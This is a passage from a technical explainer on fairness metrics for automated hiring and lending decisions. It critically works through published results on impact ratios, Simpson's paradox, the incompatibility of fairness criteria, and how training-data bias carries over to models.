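Like the lift in rule mining, the impact ratio depends on which outcome the analyst counts. In the hiring example, women are hired at 0.50 times the rate of men. The firm rejects 60% of the men and 80% of the women, so men are rejected at 0.75 times the rate of women. The two ratios differ more when one outcome is rare. If a bank accepts 2% of men and 1% of women, the ratio is 0.50 for acceptances and 0.99 for rejections. The mean difference and the odds ratio each have the same size whichever outcome is counted.

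Žliobaitė tested six measures in a simulation. Each run began with 10,000 people with randomly assigned scores and groups, so there was no discrimination. To add a chosen amount, say 30%, the simulation picked 30% of the people at random and reassigned their groups so that the highest scores among them belonged to the favoured group. It then accepted the people with the highest scores overall. Žliobaitė averaged 100 runs for each setting and checked whether the measures recovered the amount added.

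The normalised difference worked well in every setting. The mean difference worked well only when the groups were about equal in size and the firm accepted about half of the applicants. With 90% of people in the protected group and 90% accepted, it stayed close to zero even when discrimination was nearly total, because its maximum in this case is 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.11. Mutual information, which Kamishima and colleagues used as a penalty, had the same problem, and it also cannot show which group is at a disadvantage.

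Ratios tended to exaggerate discrimination when few people were accepted. When the protected group makes up 90% of people, the acceptance rate is 10% and only 10% discrimination is added, the simulated firm accepts on average 19% of the favoured group and 9% of the protected group. The impact ratio is 0.47, worse than in the hiring example, although the program left 90% of the people alone. Ratios also make it hard to compare discrimination against one group with discrimination against the other, because a disadvantage to the protected group can lower the impact ratio only to 0, while a disadvantage to the favoured group can raise it without limit. Žliobaitė advises against ratios and recommends the normalised difference, or the mean difference if the groups and outcomes are well balanced. With either measure, the analyst should first divide people into segments with similar qualifications.

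The simulation was bound to favour the normalised difference, though, because Žliobaitė's definition of discrimination is in effect that measure. Among the people whose groups the program rearranged, the mean difference is the largest possible, and among everyone else it is zero on average. The overall mean difference is therefore the maximum multiplied by the share of people whose groups were rearranged, and dividing by the maximum gives back that share.

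Under another definition of discrimination, the impact ratio is steadier than the normalised difference. Suppose a manager chooses fairly and then throws away half of the successful women's applications at random. If the firm hires 10% of the men, it hires 5% of the women, and the impact ratio is 0.50 whatever the mix of applicants. The normalised difference is 0.09 if a tenth of the applicants are men and 0.47 if nine-tenths are. An analyst who knows nothing about how the discrimination happened cannot tell which measure suits the case.

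### Rare outcomes and small samples

In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) tried to study measures without choosing a dataset, a model or a type of discrimination. A table like the one for the hiring example has eight cells, four for each sex. The researchers generated all 553,270,671 ways of distributing 56 people among eight cells and computed six measures for each resulting table. They then looked at how the results changed with group sizes and with the share of people whose true outcome is positive.

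Gaps in acceptance rates and accuracy were the most stable. They could take many different values in every setting, and the chance of a gap of exactly zero hardly changed. The gap in true-positive rates could take only a few values when few people were truly positive. In the most extreme case, only two of the 56 people were. If each group has one of them, each group's true-positive rate can only be 0 or 1, so the gap must be −1, 0 or 1. If both are in the same group, the other group has no true-positive rate. Precision was the least stable. Its gaps were skewed towards one group or the other when the groups differed in size, and a gap of exactly zero became much more likely when the share of positives was very low or very high.

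These likelihoods depend on the assumption that all the tables are equally probable, which Brzezinski and colleagues admit is a strong one. For every table with an accuracy above 50%, there is another with the decisions reversed and an accuracy below 50%, so the count includes as many bad models as good ones. The researchers reply that even good models sometimes fail when circumstances change, that standards differ between uses, and that their approach needs fewer assumptions, though equal probability is itself a substantial one. If a firm tossed a coin for each of ten qualified women, it would be 252 times as likely to hire five of them as all ten, yet the researchers give both results the same weight. Their findings about which values a measure can take do not depend on this assumption, but their probabilities of perfect fairness are not forecasts for real models.

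The researchers also trained six kinds of model on samples of 1,100 people from the Adult data, with the share of high earners ranging from 1% to 99%. The gaps in acceptance rate and accuracy were again the steadiest, and the gap in precision was the least steady. With 1% high earners, a test set of a third of the sample contains about four of them, so changing the prediction for one of them moves the true-positive rate for that person's sex by about 50 percentage points.

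Žliobaitė found that the mean difference is sensitive to imbalance, while Brzezinski and colleagues found it among the most stable measures. The results are compatible because Žliobaitė changed how many people were accepted, while Brzezinski and colleagues changed how many deserved to be accepted, which is not used to calculate the mean difference.

Even without such extremes, some measures are less certain than others because they use fewer of the records. This is how the gaps in the hiring example compare with their standard errors:

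| Gap between women and men | People it depends on | Size | Standard error | Size divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | All 200 | 0.20 | 0.063 | 3.2 |
| True-positive rate | 80 qualified | 0.20 | 0.112 | 1.8 |
| False-positive rate | 120 unqualified | 0.03 | 0.052 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 60 hired | 0.125 | 0.110 | 1.1 |

Only the first gap passes the usual significance threshold of about 2. The gap in true-positive rates is just as large, but chance might explain it. The firm would need about a fifth more applicants, with the same rates, for that gap to be significant. The impact ratio of 0.50 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.32 to 0.79. So two measures may disagree about a firm because one of them had too little data, and a report that gives only the size of each gap won't show this.

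### Splitting and merging groups

Žliobaitė's advice to compare people with similar qualifications leads to another difficulty, since a gap can appear, vanish or reverse when an analyst divides a file. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on 125 employees in two sectors:

| | Women with high incomes | Men with high incomes | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 of 50 (0.20) | 15 of 75 (0.20) | 0 |
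| First sector | 9 of 29 (0.31) | 3 of 33 (0.09) | −0.22 |
| Second sector | 1 of 21 (0.05) | 12 of 42 (0.29) | 0.24 |

The overall rates are equal, but women are far ahead in one sector and far behind in the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that context changes the level of discrimination and define a score that takes context into account. To compute it, an analyst groups everyone with the same explanatory attributes into a stratum, then averages the strata's mean differences, weighting each by its stratum's size.

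This score hides both gaps in their own table. The two sectors nearly cancel out, giving an average of (62 × −0.219 + 63 × 0.238) / 125, or about 0.01. Under the 0.05 limit that Liu and colleagues use in their experiments, the whole file would count as free of significant discrimination. They prove in Lemma 1 that the average is never further from zero than the most extreme stratum, so if every stratum is within the limit, the average is too. But the table shows that the average can be within the limit when individual strata are not. An auditor who reports only the average would miss the gap affecting women in the second sector.

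Averaging the absolute values of the gaps would give 0.23 and reveal the problem. But chance alone produces some gap in almost every stratum, and these gaps would no longer cancel. Reporting each stratum separately, with its standard error, is safer.

Cancelling is one form of Simpson's paradox, and a reversal is another. Suppose the 200 applicants in the hiring example applied for two different jobs:

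| | Women hired | Men hired |
|---|---|---|
| First job | 12 of 20 (0.60) | 39 of 80 (0.49) |
| Second job | 8 of 80 (0.10) | 1 of 20 (0.05) |
| Both jobs | 20 of 100 (0.20) | 40 of 100 (0.40) |

The firm hires women at a higher rate than men for each job, but it hires men at twice the rate overall because most of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. The original figures of 20 women and 40 men could therefore come from a firm that favours women in every decision it makes. Whether the overall gap still matters depends on why the women applied where they did. If recruiters steered them towards the job that was harder to get, comparing men and women within each job would hide that discrimination.

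By Lemma 3, the general result, a file with no gap can split into two parts with the largest possible gaps. For example, the firm might accept all the women and no men in one part, and all the men and no women in the other. Two parts with small gaps can also combine into a file with a large one. Suppose a bank accepts 40% of men and 40% of women in one town, and 4% of men and 2% of women in another. If 200 men and 100 women apply in the first town, and 100 men and 200 women in the second, the overall rates are 28% for men and about 15% for women. The gap is at most two points in each town, but about 13 points overall.

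Liu and colleagues infer that an analyst should examine each stratum as a whole rather than subsets of it. This doesn't settle much, because what counts as a whole stratum depends on the list of explanatory attributes. Adding another attribute turns what were subsets into strata.

A longer list also makes the strata smaller. In the German credit file, the most extreme stratum that Liu and colleagues found had the maximum score of 1, but it contained only five people. The bank had approved all three members of one group and refused both members of the other. If the bank had approved three of the five at random, it would have produced this pattern one time in ten. Among hundreds of small strata, some will show a pattern like this by chance.

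Small strata also distort the average. Liu and colleagues observed that a file's score falls as they add explanatory attributes, which they consider reasonable because more attributes can justify more of the gap. But they also score a stratum as zero if it contains nobody from one of the groups. If an analyst added attributes until each person was alone in a stratum, the score would be zero for any bank, so part of the fall may come from a lack of people to compare.

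### Correlation and discrimination

In Lemma 6, Liu and colleagues correctly state that the mean difference is zero exactly when the outcome and the protected attribute are independent. They also claim that "less correlation does not mean less discrimination", although it seems natural to expect more discrimination when an outcome is more closely related to sex. They measure correlation by how far the odds ratio is from 1, and discrimination by the mean difference.

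Their example does not support the second part. In the first of their two groups, the acceptance rates are 2/3 and 1/2, which gives an odds ratio of 2 and a difference of 0.17. In the second, the rates are 1/2 and 1/6, which gives an odds ratio of 5 and a difference of 0.33. The less correlated group therefore has the smaller difference, but the lemma was supposed to show that this is not always so. Liu and colleagues reached the opposite answer because of a sign error.

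No choice of numbers makes the same construction work. Its two adjustable quantities, m and w, give odds ratios of m and 1/w. The first group is less correlated only if m < 1/w, which means mw < 1, but its difference, computed correctly, is larger only if mw > 1.

The claim itself is true, as a different example shows. If one firm accepts 60% of men and 50% of women, the odds ratio is 1.5 and the mean difference is 0.10. If another accepts 4% of men and 1% of women, the odds ratio is 4.1 and the mean difference is 0.03. Measured by the odds ratio, the first firm has the weaker correlation, but its mean difference is larger. The ordinary correlation coefficient can also disagree with the mean difference. With equal numbers of male and female applicants, the coefficient is 0.10 for the first firm and 0.12 for a firm that accepts 5% of men and 1% of women, even though that firm's mean difference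 is only 0.04.

The lemma therefore describes a disagreement between measures, not a fact about discrimination. Under the four-fifths rule, the firm that accepts 60% of men and 50% of women would pass, with an impact ratio of 0.83, and the firm that accepts 4% of men and 1% of women would fail, with a ratio of 0.25. But for every 100 applicants of each sex, the first firm accepts ten fewer women than men, and the second accepts three fewer.

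### Criteria that cannot hold together

An analyst can live with two measures that rank firms differently. A harder conflict arises when a firm has to meet several criteria at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that explains the COMPAS dispute and applies to any yes-or-no decision. Let p be a group's base rate. In hiring terms, the share of the group that is qualified and hired is p × TPR, where TPR is the true-positive rate. The share that is unqualified and hired is (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false-positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two, so the second divided by the first equals (1 − precision) / precision. Rearranging gives:

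FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

For the women in the hiring example, this is 0.30/0.70 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.50 = 0.07, and for the men it is 0.50/0.50 × 0.125/0.875 × 0.70 = 0.10. Both values match the table.

If the firm equalizes precision and the true-positive rate across the sexes, the last two factors are equal, but the first is 0.43 for women and 1 for men, so the false-positive rates must differ in the same ratio. If the firm keeps its decisions about men and hires 21 qualified and three unqualified women, precision is 0.875 and the true-positive rate is 0.70 for both sexes, but the false-positive rate is 0.04 for women and 0.10 for men. Better training data or a better algorithm could not equalize the false-positive rates without making precision or the true-positive rate unequal.

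Summaries of the result often overlook an exception. If a firm hires nobody who is unqualified, precision is 1 and every false-positive rate is 0, whatever the base rates. It could then meet both equalised odds and predictive parity by hiring half of the qualified women and half of the qualified men, while turning away 40 qualified candidates. Rejected men would still be more likely to be qualified than rejected women: 25 of the 75 rejected men would be qualified (0.33), compared with 15 of the 85 rejected women (0.18). The stricter form of predictive parity rules this case out.

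Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that estimate probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the women with a score of 0.6, 60% are qualified, and so are 60% of the men with that score. The same holds for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified women and qualified men have the same average score.
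- Balance for the negative class: unqualified women and unqualified men have the same average score.

The theorem is that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. The proof is short. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x the average score of unqualified people, which the balance conditions make the same for both sexes. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to the number of qualified people in it. Per member of the group, this gives:

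(1 − p)x + py = p

For women in the hiring example, the equation is 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3, and for men it is 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5. The only solution to both is x = 0 and y = 1, so every qualified person must score 1 and every unqualified person 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions, including the useless one where everyone gets the same score.

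The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human assessors as much as to a program. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that when base rates differ, equal average scores, the counterpart of statistical parity, conflict with calibration. Equal average scores then also conflict with the two balance conditions taken together, if qualified people score higher on average than unqualified ones.

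Smaller sets of criteria are easier to satisfy together. Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined seven common measures, among them equal acceptance rates, true-positive rates, false-positive rates, precision and accuracy. They found that a non-trivial model can satisfy any two of them at once across a range of base rates. They identified 12 combinations to which no further measure could be added, seven with two measures and five with three.

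Two measures that can be met together in general may still be impossible for a particular firm to meet together. If the firm in the hiring example leaves its decisions about men unchanged, it can meet both statistical parity and equal opportunity by hiring 21 qualified and 19 unqualified women, which few employers would want to do. It cannot meet both statistical parity and predictive parity, because it would have to hire 40 women, 35 of them qualified, and there are only 30 qualified women.

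### How much a small tolerance helps

Few auditors demand exact equality, so it matters whether the conflict survives when a firm may miss each criterion by a little. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that it does, in a sense. If the three conditions hold to within a proportion ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or the average score of qualified people is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where:

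f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

This limit approaches zero as ε does, but slowly. It is 0.105 when ε is 1% and 0.32 when ε is 5%. At 5%, the theorem therefore places no restriction on groups whose base rates differ by 0.20, as in the hiring example. It restricts such groups only when the conditions hold to within about 2.6%.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, explored the space that this leaves. They first considered false-positive rates, false-negative rates and accuracy, allowing each to differ between groups by up to γ. If the base rates differ by D, the share of all combinations of the two error rates that a model could have is:

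4γ/D − 4γ²/D²

With base rates of 0.30 and 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.05, the share is 0.75. This overstates the practical choice because it includes useless models. The formula amounts to requiring that a group's false-positive and false-negative rates differ by no more than 2γ/D, here 0.50. A coin toss meets this condition, and half of the allowed combinations are worse than a coin toss. The formula also shows that these three measures conflict less sharply than Bell and colleagues suggest. For example, if both error rates are 20% in both groups, accuracy is 80% in both, whatever the base rates.

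The real conflict is with precision. Bell and colleagues had no formula for it, so they counted solutions on a grid of percentages. Across all pairs of base rates, the number of solutions rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 0.10. With a tolerance of 0.05, there were many solutions when the base rates differed by less than 0.20, especially when both were close to 50%.

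The hiring example is at the edge of this range, and it has a solution. If the firm hires 25 women, 21 of them qualified, and keeps its decisions about men, the true-positive rates are both 0.70. Precision is 0.84 for women and 0.875 for men, and the false-positive rates are 0.06 and 0.10. All three gaps are below 0.05. However, a tolerance in percentage points allows large relative differences between small rates, and an unqualified man is still 75% more likely to be hired than an unqualified woman. The impact ratio is 0.625, so the firm would still fail the four-fifths rule.

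Bell and colleagues searched 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets for lists of people that approximately met all three criteria. They capped the lists' precision at 70%, to imitate an imperfect model, and did not allow meeting the criteria to lower it. For employment in New York, where the base rates of four racial groups ranged from 42% to 50%, they found such lists at every length they tried. For diabetes in Bangladesh, where the rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, only lists with 5% to 10% of the patients met the criteria. They found no such lists for one Ukrainian school exam, where the rates were 4% and 11%.

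But their program chose people for the lists knowing their true outcomes. Bell and colleagues argue that if a suitable list exists, so does a model that selects it, because a model could store the answer for each person. Such a model would be useless for new applicants. The experiment shows that approximate fairness on three criteria is mathematically possible in many populations, but not that anyone could achieve it with the information an employer or doctor has. It is also harder to achieve across combinations of sex and race, since the gaps in base rates between these smaller groups are at least as wide as those between the larger ones.

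### When measures disagree in practice

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes an index of how much fairness metrics disagree about a single system. The index compares how different metrics score and rank the same groups, with 0 for perfect agreement. It was between 1.10 and 1.14 for a face recognition model, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement, and between 0.99 and 1.05 for a second model.

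The evidence is weak. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed divided people by the first letter of their names, and the results say nothing about race or sex. The published figures for the four groups also agree with each other:

| Group | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
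| D | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

On all three measures, group A does best and group D worst. The index formula still gives 0.91 for these figures, because high accuracy is good and high error rates are bad, so the rankings run in opposite directions. Converting accuracy into an error rate first lowers the index to 0.02. Alsayed's formula omits this step, which may explain much of the reported disagreement.

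Other conflicts between measures are real, and Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue that researchers should stop trying to eliminate them. They say each metric expresses what some people mean by fairness, so dropping one leaves out their view. They also claim that optimising for several conflicting metrics makes models more robust, because a model cannot do well on all of them by exploiting a quirk of one. Much of their evidence for this comes from other areas of machine learning, such as training one model on several image tasks, so it is only suggestive for hiring or lending.

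Removing discrimination sometimes makes a loss of accuracy unavoidable. Zhao and Gordon showed that if a model has equal acceptance rates, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the gap in their base rates. This result is close to the limit that Kamiran and Calders proved. With equal opportunity or equalised odds, the loss of accuracy depends more on how well the model predicts.

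Dai and Xiao recommend reporting many metrics and agreeing on how much inconsistency is acceptable. This suits an auditor who wants a full picture better than a firm that publishes its own results, because the firm in the hiring example could truthfully report equal accuracy for women and men and leave everything else in an appendix. Having more measures makes it more important that someone outside the firm chooses the main one before the results are known.

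## How a model's discrimination relates to its training data

A firm can compute the mean difference for its managers' recorded decisions (the data score) and for the decisions of a model trained on them (the model score). If the data score determined the model score, the firm could make its model fair by cleaning its records. Calders and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Why Unbiased Computational Processes Can Lead to Discriminative Decision Procedures*, expected a model to be free of discrimination if its training data were unbiased and discrimination-free. Five years later, Liu and colleagues went further than their evidence supports when they concluded that the two scores are independent and that changing the training data cannot make models fair. A short calculation shows how closely the two scores must agree.

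### Three faults in the data

Learning algorithms usually assume that the people a model will be applied to resemble those in its training data, and that the data describe those people well. Calders and Žliobaitė identify three ways these assumptions fail.

The labels may be incorrect, as when managers held women to a higher standard. Labels can also go out of date. A bank that uses old records to guess which customers have high incomes will underestimate women's incomes, because women earned 59 cents for every dollar men earned in 1979 but 81 cents in 2009.

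Calders and Žliobaitė say that prejudice can make a label wrong only if the label involves human judgement, such as whether a candidate is suitable, and not if it records a fact, such as whether a borrower repaid. But even an accurate label can be the wrong thing to predict, as with the health-care program that predicted cost.

A training sample may be unrepresentative even if every label in it is correct. For example, if police routinely test young drivers for alcohol but test drivers over 40 only when they strongly suspect them of being drunk, many of the middle-aged women in the resulting data will have failed the test. A model trained on this data could predict that middle-aged women are especially likely to drive drunk.

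The data may also lack an attribute that matters. In a hypothetical dataset of eight drivers, three of the four aggressive drivers are high-risk and none of the four calm ones are. An insurer cannot observe driving style, so its model relies on sex and age, which are related to driving style. A calm man then pays more than an aggressive woman of the same age with the same car.

Training separate models for women and men does not help if the labels are biased. In another of their examples, a university accepts men with test scores above about 70 and women with scores above about 80. A model trained only on women's files has no information about sex, but it still learns the higher standard.

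### Leaving out ethnicity

Žliobaitė works through a case of missing data with ten imaginary employees.

| | Years of education | Monthly salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 600, 700, 800, 900, 1,500 |
| Natives | 1, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 1,100, 1,600, 1,700, 1,900, 2,000 |

Their employers pay everyone 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, then take 500 off if the person is an immigrant. An analyst who does not know this, and who leaves out ethnicity to be fair, fits a straight line to education and salary:

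salary = 602 + 128 × education

The line overstates the value of education and sets too low a starting salary. To see why, let x be education, let s be 1 for immigrants and 0 for natives, and let u be random noise. The true rule is:

y = b₀ + b₁x + βs + u

The ordinary method of fitting a line gives it a slope of Cov(x, y) / Var(x), the covariance of education and salary divided by the variance of education. Substituting the true rule for y gives:

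fitted slope = b₁ + β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

The second term is the omitted-variable bias. In the example, β is −500, the covariance is −0.65 and the variance is 11.61, so the bias is 28 and the slope is 128. The line must also pass through the averages, 5.3 years of education and a salary of 1,280, so the starting salary is 1,280 − 128 × 5.3, or about 602. Immigrants have less education on average, so the slope includes part of their ethnic penalty as if it were an effect of schooling. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct this.

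Žliobaitė concludes that leaving out the protected attribute is likely to amplify discrimination. This is true compared with a model that adds 100 to the salary for each year of education, but not compared with the records. Immigrants' recorded salaries are 760 lower on average, with 260 due to education and 500 to prejudice. The fitted line reduces this gap to about 333, so only 73 of the 500 remains.

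In a linear model like this one, the average penalty that remains after leaving out ethnicity is β × r², where r is the correlation between education and ethnicity. Since r² is at most 1, leaving out ethnicity cannot increase the average penalty. With many permitted attributes, r² becomes the share of the variation in ethnicity that they jointly explain. If they predict everyone's ethnicity perfectly, the whole 500 remains.

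Žliobaitė's remedy is to include ethnicity during training, which recovers the true rule, and then replace the ethnicity term with a constant c that is the same for everyone. The choice of c depends on whose pay was right:

| Assumption | c | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natives' pay was correct | 0 | 1,000 + 100 × education |
| Immigrants' pay was correct | −500 | 500 + 100 × education |
| An average, weighted by group size | −250 | 750 + 100 × education |

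Žliobaitė recommends the weighted average because the majority's pay is probably correct. That argument does not apply to this example because the groups are the same size, but the average has the practical advantage of leaving the total wage bill unchanged.

The remedy works only if the equation is right. If employers also paid immigrants less for each extra year of education, replacing one constant with another would not be enough. The file must also include everything else that affects pay. If language skills matter and the file has no column for them, the 500 may partly reflect those skills, and removing it would also erase a legitimate difference. Using the remedy also means accepting education as a fair reason for the remaining gap of 260, even if immigrants had less access to schools.

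### Balanced records, unequal decisions

In the salary example, the records were already discriminatory. Liu and colleagues give a case of four people in which they are not.

| | Recorded outcome | Measured performance | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | Favourable | High | Favourable |
| Second woman | Unfavourable | Low | Unfavourable |
| First man | Favourable | Low | Unfavourable |
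| Second man | Unfavourable | Low | Unfavourable |

Half of each sex has a favourable outcome, so the data score is 0. The most accurate rule based on performance favours people with high performance. It makes one mistake, about the first man, and so puts men at a disadvantage, favouring half of the women and none of the men. Liu and colleagues give the model score as 0.5 because they subtract the men's rate from the women's. Subtracting the other way gives −0.5.

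This is a case of missing data, since the performance measure identifies the successful woman but not the successful man. It therefore does not contradict Calders and Žliobaitė, who required the data to be unbiased as well as balanced. Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a model's inputs may be independent of the protected attribute, but this is backwards. If performance were independent of sex, equal shares of women and men would have high scores, and any rule based on performance alone would favour them equally often.

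Their Lemma 2 states that a model's score equals the data score if the model reproduces every recorded outcome, and that the two scores are "independent" if it makes any errors. In statistics, "independent" would mean that knowing the data score gives no information about the model score, but the lemma supports only the weaker claim that the data score does not determine the model score.

That weaker claim is true, but its printed proof contains a mistake. According to the proof, a model that is right about everyone in the protected group and wrong about everyone else always has a score of 1. In the hiring example, such a model would hire the same 20 women as the managers, reject the 40 men they hired and hire the 60 men they rejected. The acceptance rates would be 0.20 for women and 0.60 for men, a gap of 0.40 in the men's favour, and different records would give a different gap. The claim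 can be proved instead with a model that accepts every woman and no man, which has a score of 1 in Liu and colleagues' convention whatever the records contain.

But that model would be wrong about 80 of the 100 women and 40 of the 100 men, and no firm would use it. Liu and colleagues do not ask how far a reasonably accurate model can depart from its data. A model raises a group's acceptance rate when it accepts people whom the records reject, and lowers it when it rejects people whom the records accept. These errors partly cancel out, so the rate cannot change by more than the group's error rate. The mean difference is one group's rate minus the other's, and therefore:

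|model score − data score| ≤ men's error rate + women's error rate

In the four-person case, the error rates are 0.5 and 0, and the score changes by the full 0.5. If a model's predictions differ from the records for 5% of each sex, a data score of 0.20 guarantees a model score between 0.10 and 0.30 for the same people.

The overall error rate gives a weaker guarantee when one group is small. Suppose 10% of applicants are women and the model misclassifies 5% of all applicants. If all the misclassified applicants are women, the model misclassifies half of the women, and the score can change by 0.50. In general, the largest possible change is the overall error rate divided by the smaller group's share of the applicants.

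### Why accurate models can widen a gap

Within this limit, a model may widen or narrow the gap. One reason is that it has to turn probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose managers hired 60% of men and 40% of women, which gives a data score of 0.20, and the model's only input is sex. The most accurate rule is to hire every man and no woman, so the model score is 1. If managers hired 40% of men and 20% of women instead, the data score is still 0.20, but the most accurate rule is to hire nobody, so the model score is 0.

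This fits Žliobaitė's hypothesis that models discriminate partly because training minimises total errors regardless of whose cases the model gets wrong. Either rule in the example could arise even with correct labels and a representative sample, though better information about the applicants would help.

Liu and colleagues trained five kinds of model on four real datasets: the Adult census records, a Canadian census, the German credit file and ProPublica's recidivism data. In the recidivism data, only 14% of people had the less common outcome. The data had a discrimination score of 0.09, but a decision tree, a logistic regression and a Bayes network trained on it each scored 0.01 or 0.02. On the German data, a support vector machine scored 0 because it approved everybody. Liu and colleagues warn that a low score means little unless the model is also accurate.

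On the Adult data, the models lowered the average score only from 0.17 to 0.15 or 0.16, but they concentrated the gaps among fewer people. In the records, every stratum of people with the same explanatory attributes had a gap above the researchers' limit of 0.05, and these gaps averaged 0.17. In the predictions, only strata containing about a third of the people were over the limit, but their gaps averaged between 0.46 and 0.49. The models probably gave nearly everyone in the other strata the same answer, which leaves no gap.

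### Training on cleaned data

Liu and colleagues tested whether fair data produce fair models by cleaning the four datasets, with sex as the only protected attribute. They used a method by Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer that adjusts a naive Bayes model until its predictions are nearly equal for both sexes. They replaced the recorded outcomes with these predictions, trained the five kinds of model on the result, and measured the models' decisions about the same people.

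| Dataset | Score of the cleaned data | Scores of the five models | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.007 | 0.092 to 0.248 | 7% to 11% |
| Canadian census | 0.034 | 0.028 to 0.045 | 4% |
| German credit | 0.141 | 0.000 to 0.054 | 7% to 21% |
| Recidivism | 0.097 | 0.095 to 0.109 | 6% to 9% |

The Adult results show that cleaning the data is not always enough. Every model trained on almost perfectly balanced records scored well over the limit of 0.05. The worst model, the Bayes network, was wrong about 11% of people. If it had been equally accurate for both sexes, its score could have changed by at most 0.22, but it changed by 0.24. Since women make up only about a third of the file, the network must have been wrong about them more often than about men.

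The other datasets give little support to the conclusion that changing the training data cannot make models fair. Two of the four, the German and recidivism data, were still over the researchers' own limit after cleaning, so they don't test what happens when a model learns from fair data. Even so, the models trained on the German data were much fairer than the records. The Canadian data were within the limit, and so were all five models trained on them, which conflicts with the result from the only other dataset that tests the claim.

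Even on the Adult data, cleaning may have helped a great deal. Liu and colleagues give no comparable scores for the same models without cleaning, because their earlier experiment averaged the scores over strata and this one treats each file as a whole. When Žliobaitė massaged the Adult labels, the mean difference of a logistic regression fell by more than half.

The cleaning method may also explain why the gap returned. It can give different labels to a man and a woman whose other attributes are identical. A model later trained without access to sex cannot reproduce both labels, so it will be wrong about one of them. It may then rely on marital status or another attribute related to sex. A different cleaning method might have produced labels that the models could reproduce more closely.

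Measuring the models on their own training data is another weakness. A decision tree that memorised every cleaned record would have the same score as the data, but could still discriminate against new applicants. To check for this, the researchers would have had to test the models on people left out of training.

The limit on the change in score suggests that cleaning can work if the model also fits the cleaned labels closely in both groups. For example, if the cleaned data have a score of 0.01 and a model is wrong about 2% of each sex, its score on those data cannot exceed 0.05. A firm that checks only the data, or only the model's overall accuracy, cannot know whether cleaning has worked.

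### When a list of reasons decides the result

Liu and colleagues also describe models that they consider fair no matter how uneven the data are. They state in Lemma 4 that a decision tree is free of discrimination if it splits people only by explanatory attributes, and in Lemma 5 they extend this to any model that uses only such attributes as inputs. The proof is that people in the same stratum have the same explanatory attributes, so the model gives them all the same decision. The gap in each stratum is then zero, and so is the average.

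Both lemmas are true by definition, because the score counts only gaps between people with the same explanatory attributes. They show that a model is fair only if the list of explanatory attributes is fair. For example, if a lender counts neighbourhood as a legitimate explanatory attribute, a model that rejects every applicant from a black neighbourhood gets a perfect score.

In the German credit data, whether a model counts as discriminatory can depend entirely on which attributes are listed as protected. Liu and colleagues classify sex as an explanatory attribute in this file and protect age, being single and being foreign. By Lemma 5, a model that approved every man and no woman would then be non-discriminatory. But in their cleaning experiment, which includes the German data, sex is the only protected attribute, and the same model would have the worst possible score.

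In the recidivism data, the choice of explanatory attributes changes the criterion of fairness. The outcome in this file is a high COMPAS score, so the researchers' score for the data already measures a program's predictions. They count whether the person actually reoffended as an explanatory attribute. If it were the only one, the measure would compare reoffenders with reoffenders and everyone else with everyone else, and average the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, which is close to equalised odds. With no explanatory attributes, the measure would be statistical parity.

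The lemmas also assume that each attribute is either wholly legitimate or not legitimate at all, although a postcode, for example, can be both a fair reason for a decision and a proxy for a protected attribute. They therefore assume that the two kinds of information have already been separated, which Calders and Žliobaitė listed in 2013 as one of two urgent problems for the field.

### Which faults do the most harm

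Lists of causes do not show which ones matter most. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) damaged training data in known ways and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. In some tests they removed members of the disadvantaged group, and in others they changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They also measured how well the permitted attributes predicted group membership, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

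These are the gaps in true-positive rates for four of their eight comparisons:

| Data and protected attribute | Undamaged | Whole group removed | One-fifth of labels changed | All labels changed | Strength of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
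| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Wrong labels in the training data usually did far more harm than leaving people out of it. On the Adult data, relabeling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners widened the gap as much as removing every woman. Removing 80% of the women barely changed it, presumably because much of what predicts a high income is the same for both sexes.

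Wrong labels did more harm when the data contained strong proxies for group membership. A model that can infer sex from other features can learn a harsher rule for women and leave its decisions about men almost unchanged. Without such proxies, wrong labels about one group also make the model harsher towards the other. This happened with the employment and COMPAS data, where the gap stayed small partly because the model also missed more people in the favoured group. The strong proxies for sex in the Adult data may help explain why Liu and colleagues' models became unequal again after cleaning.

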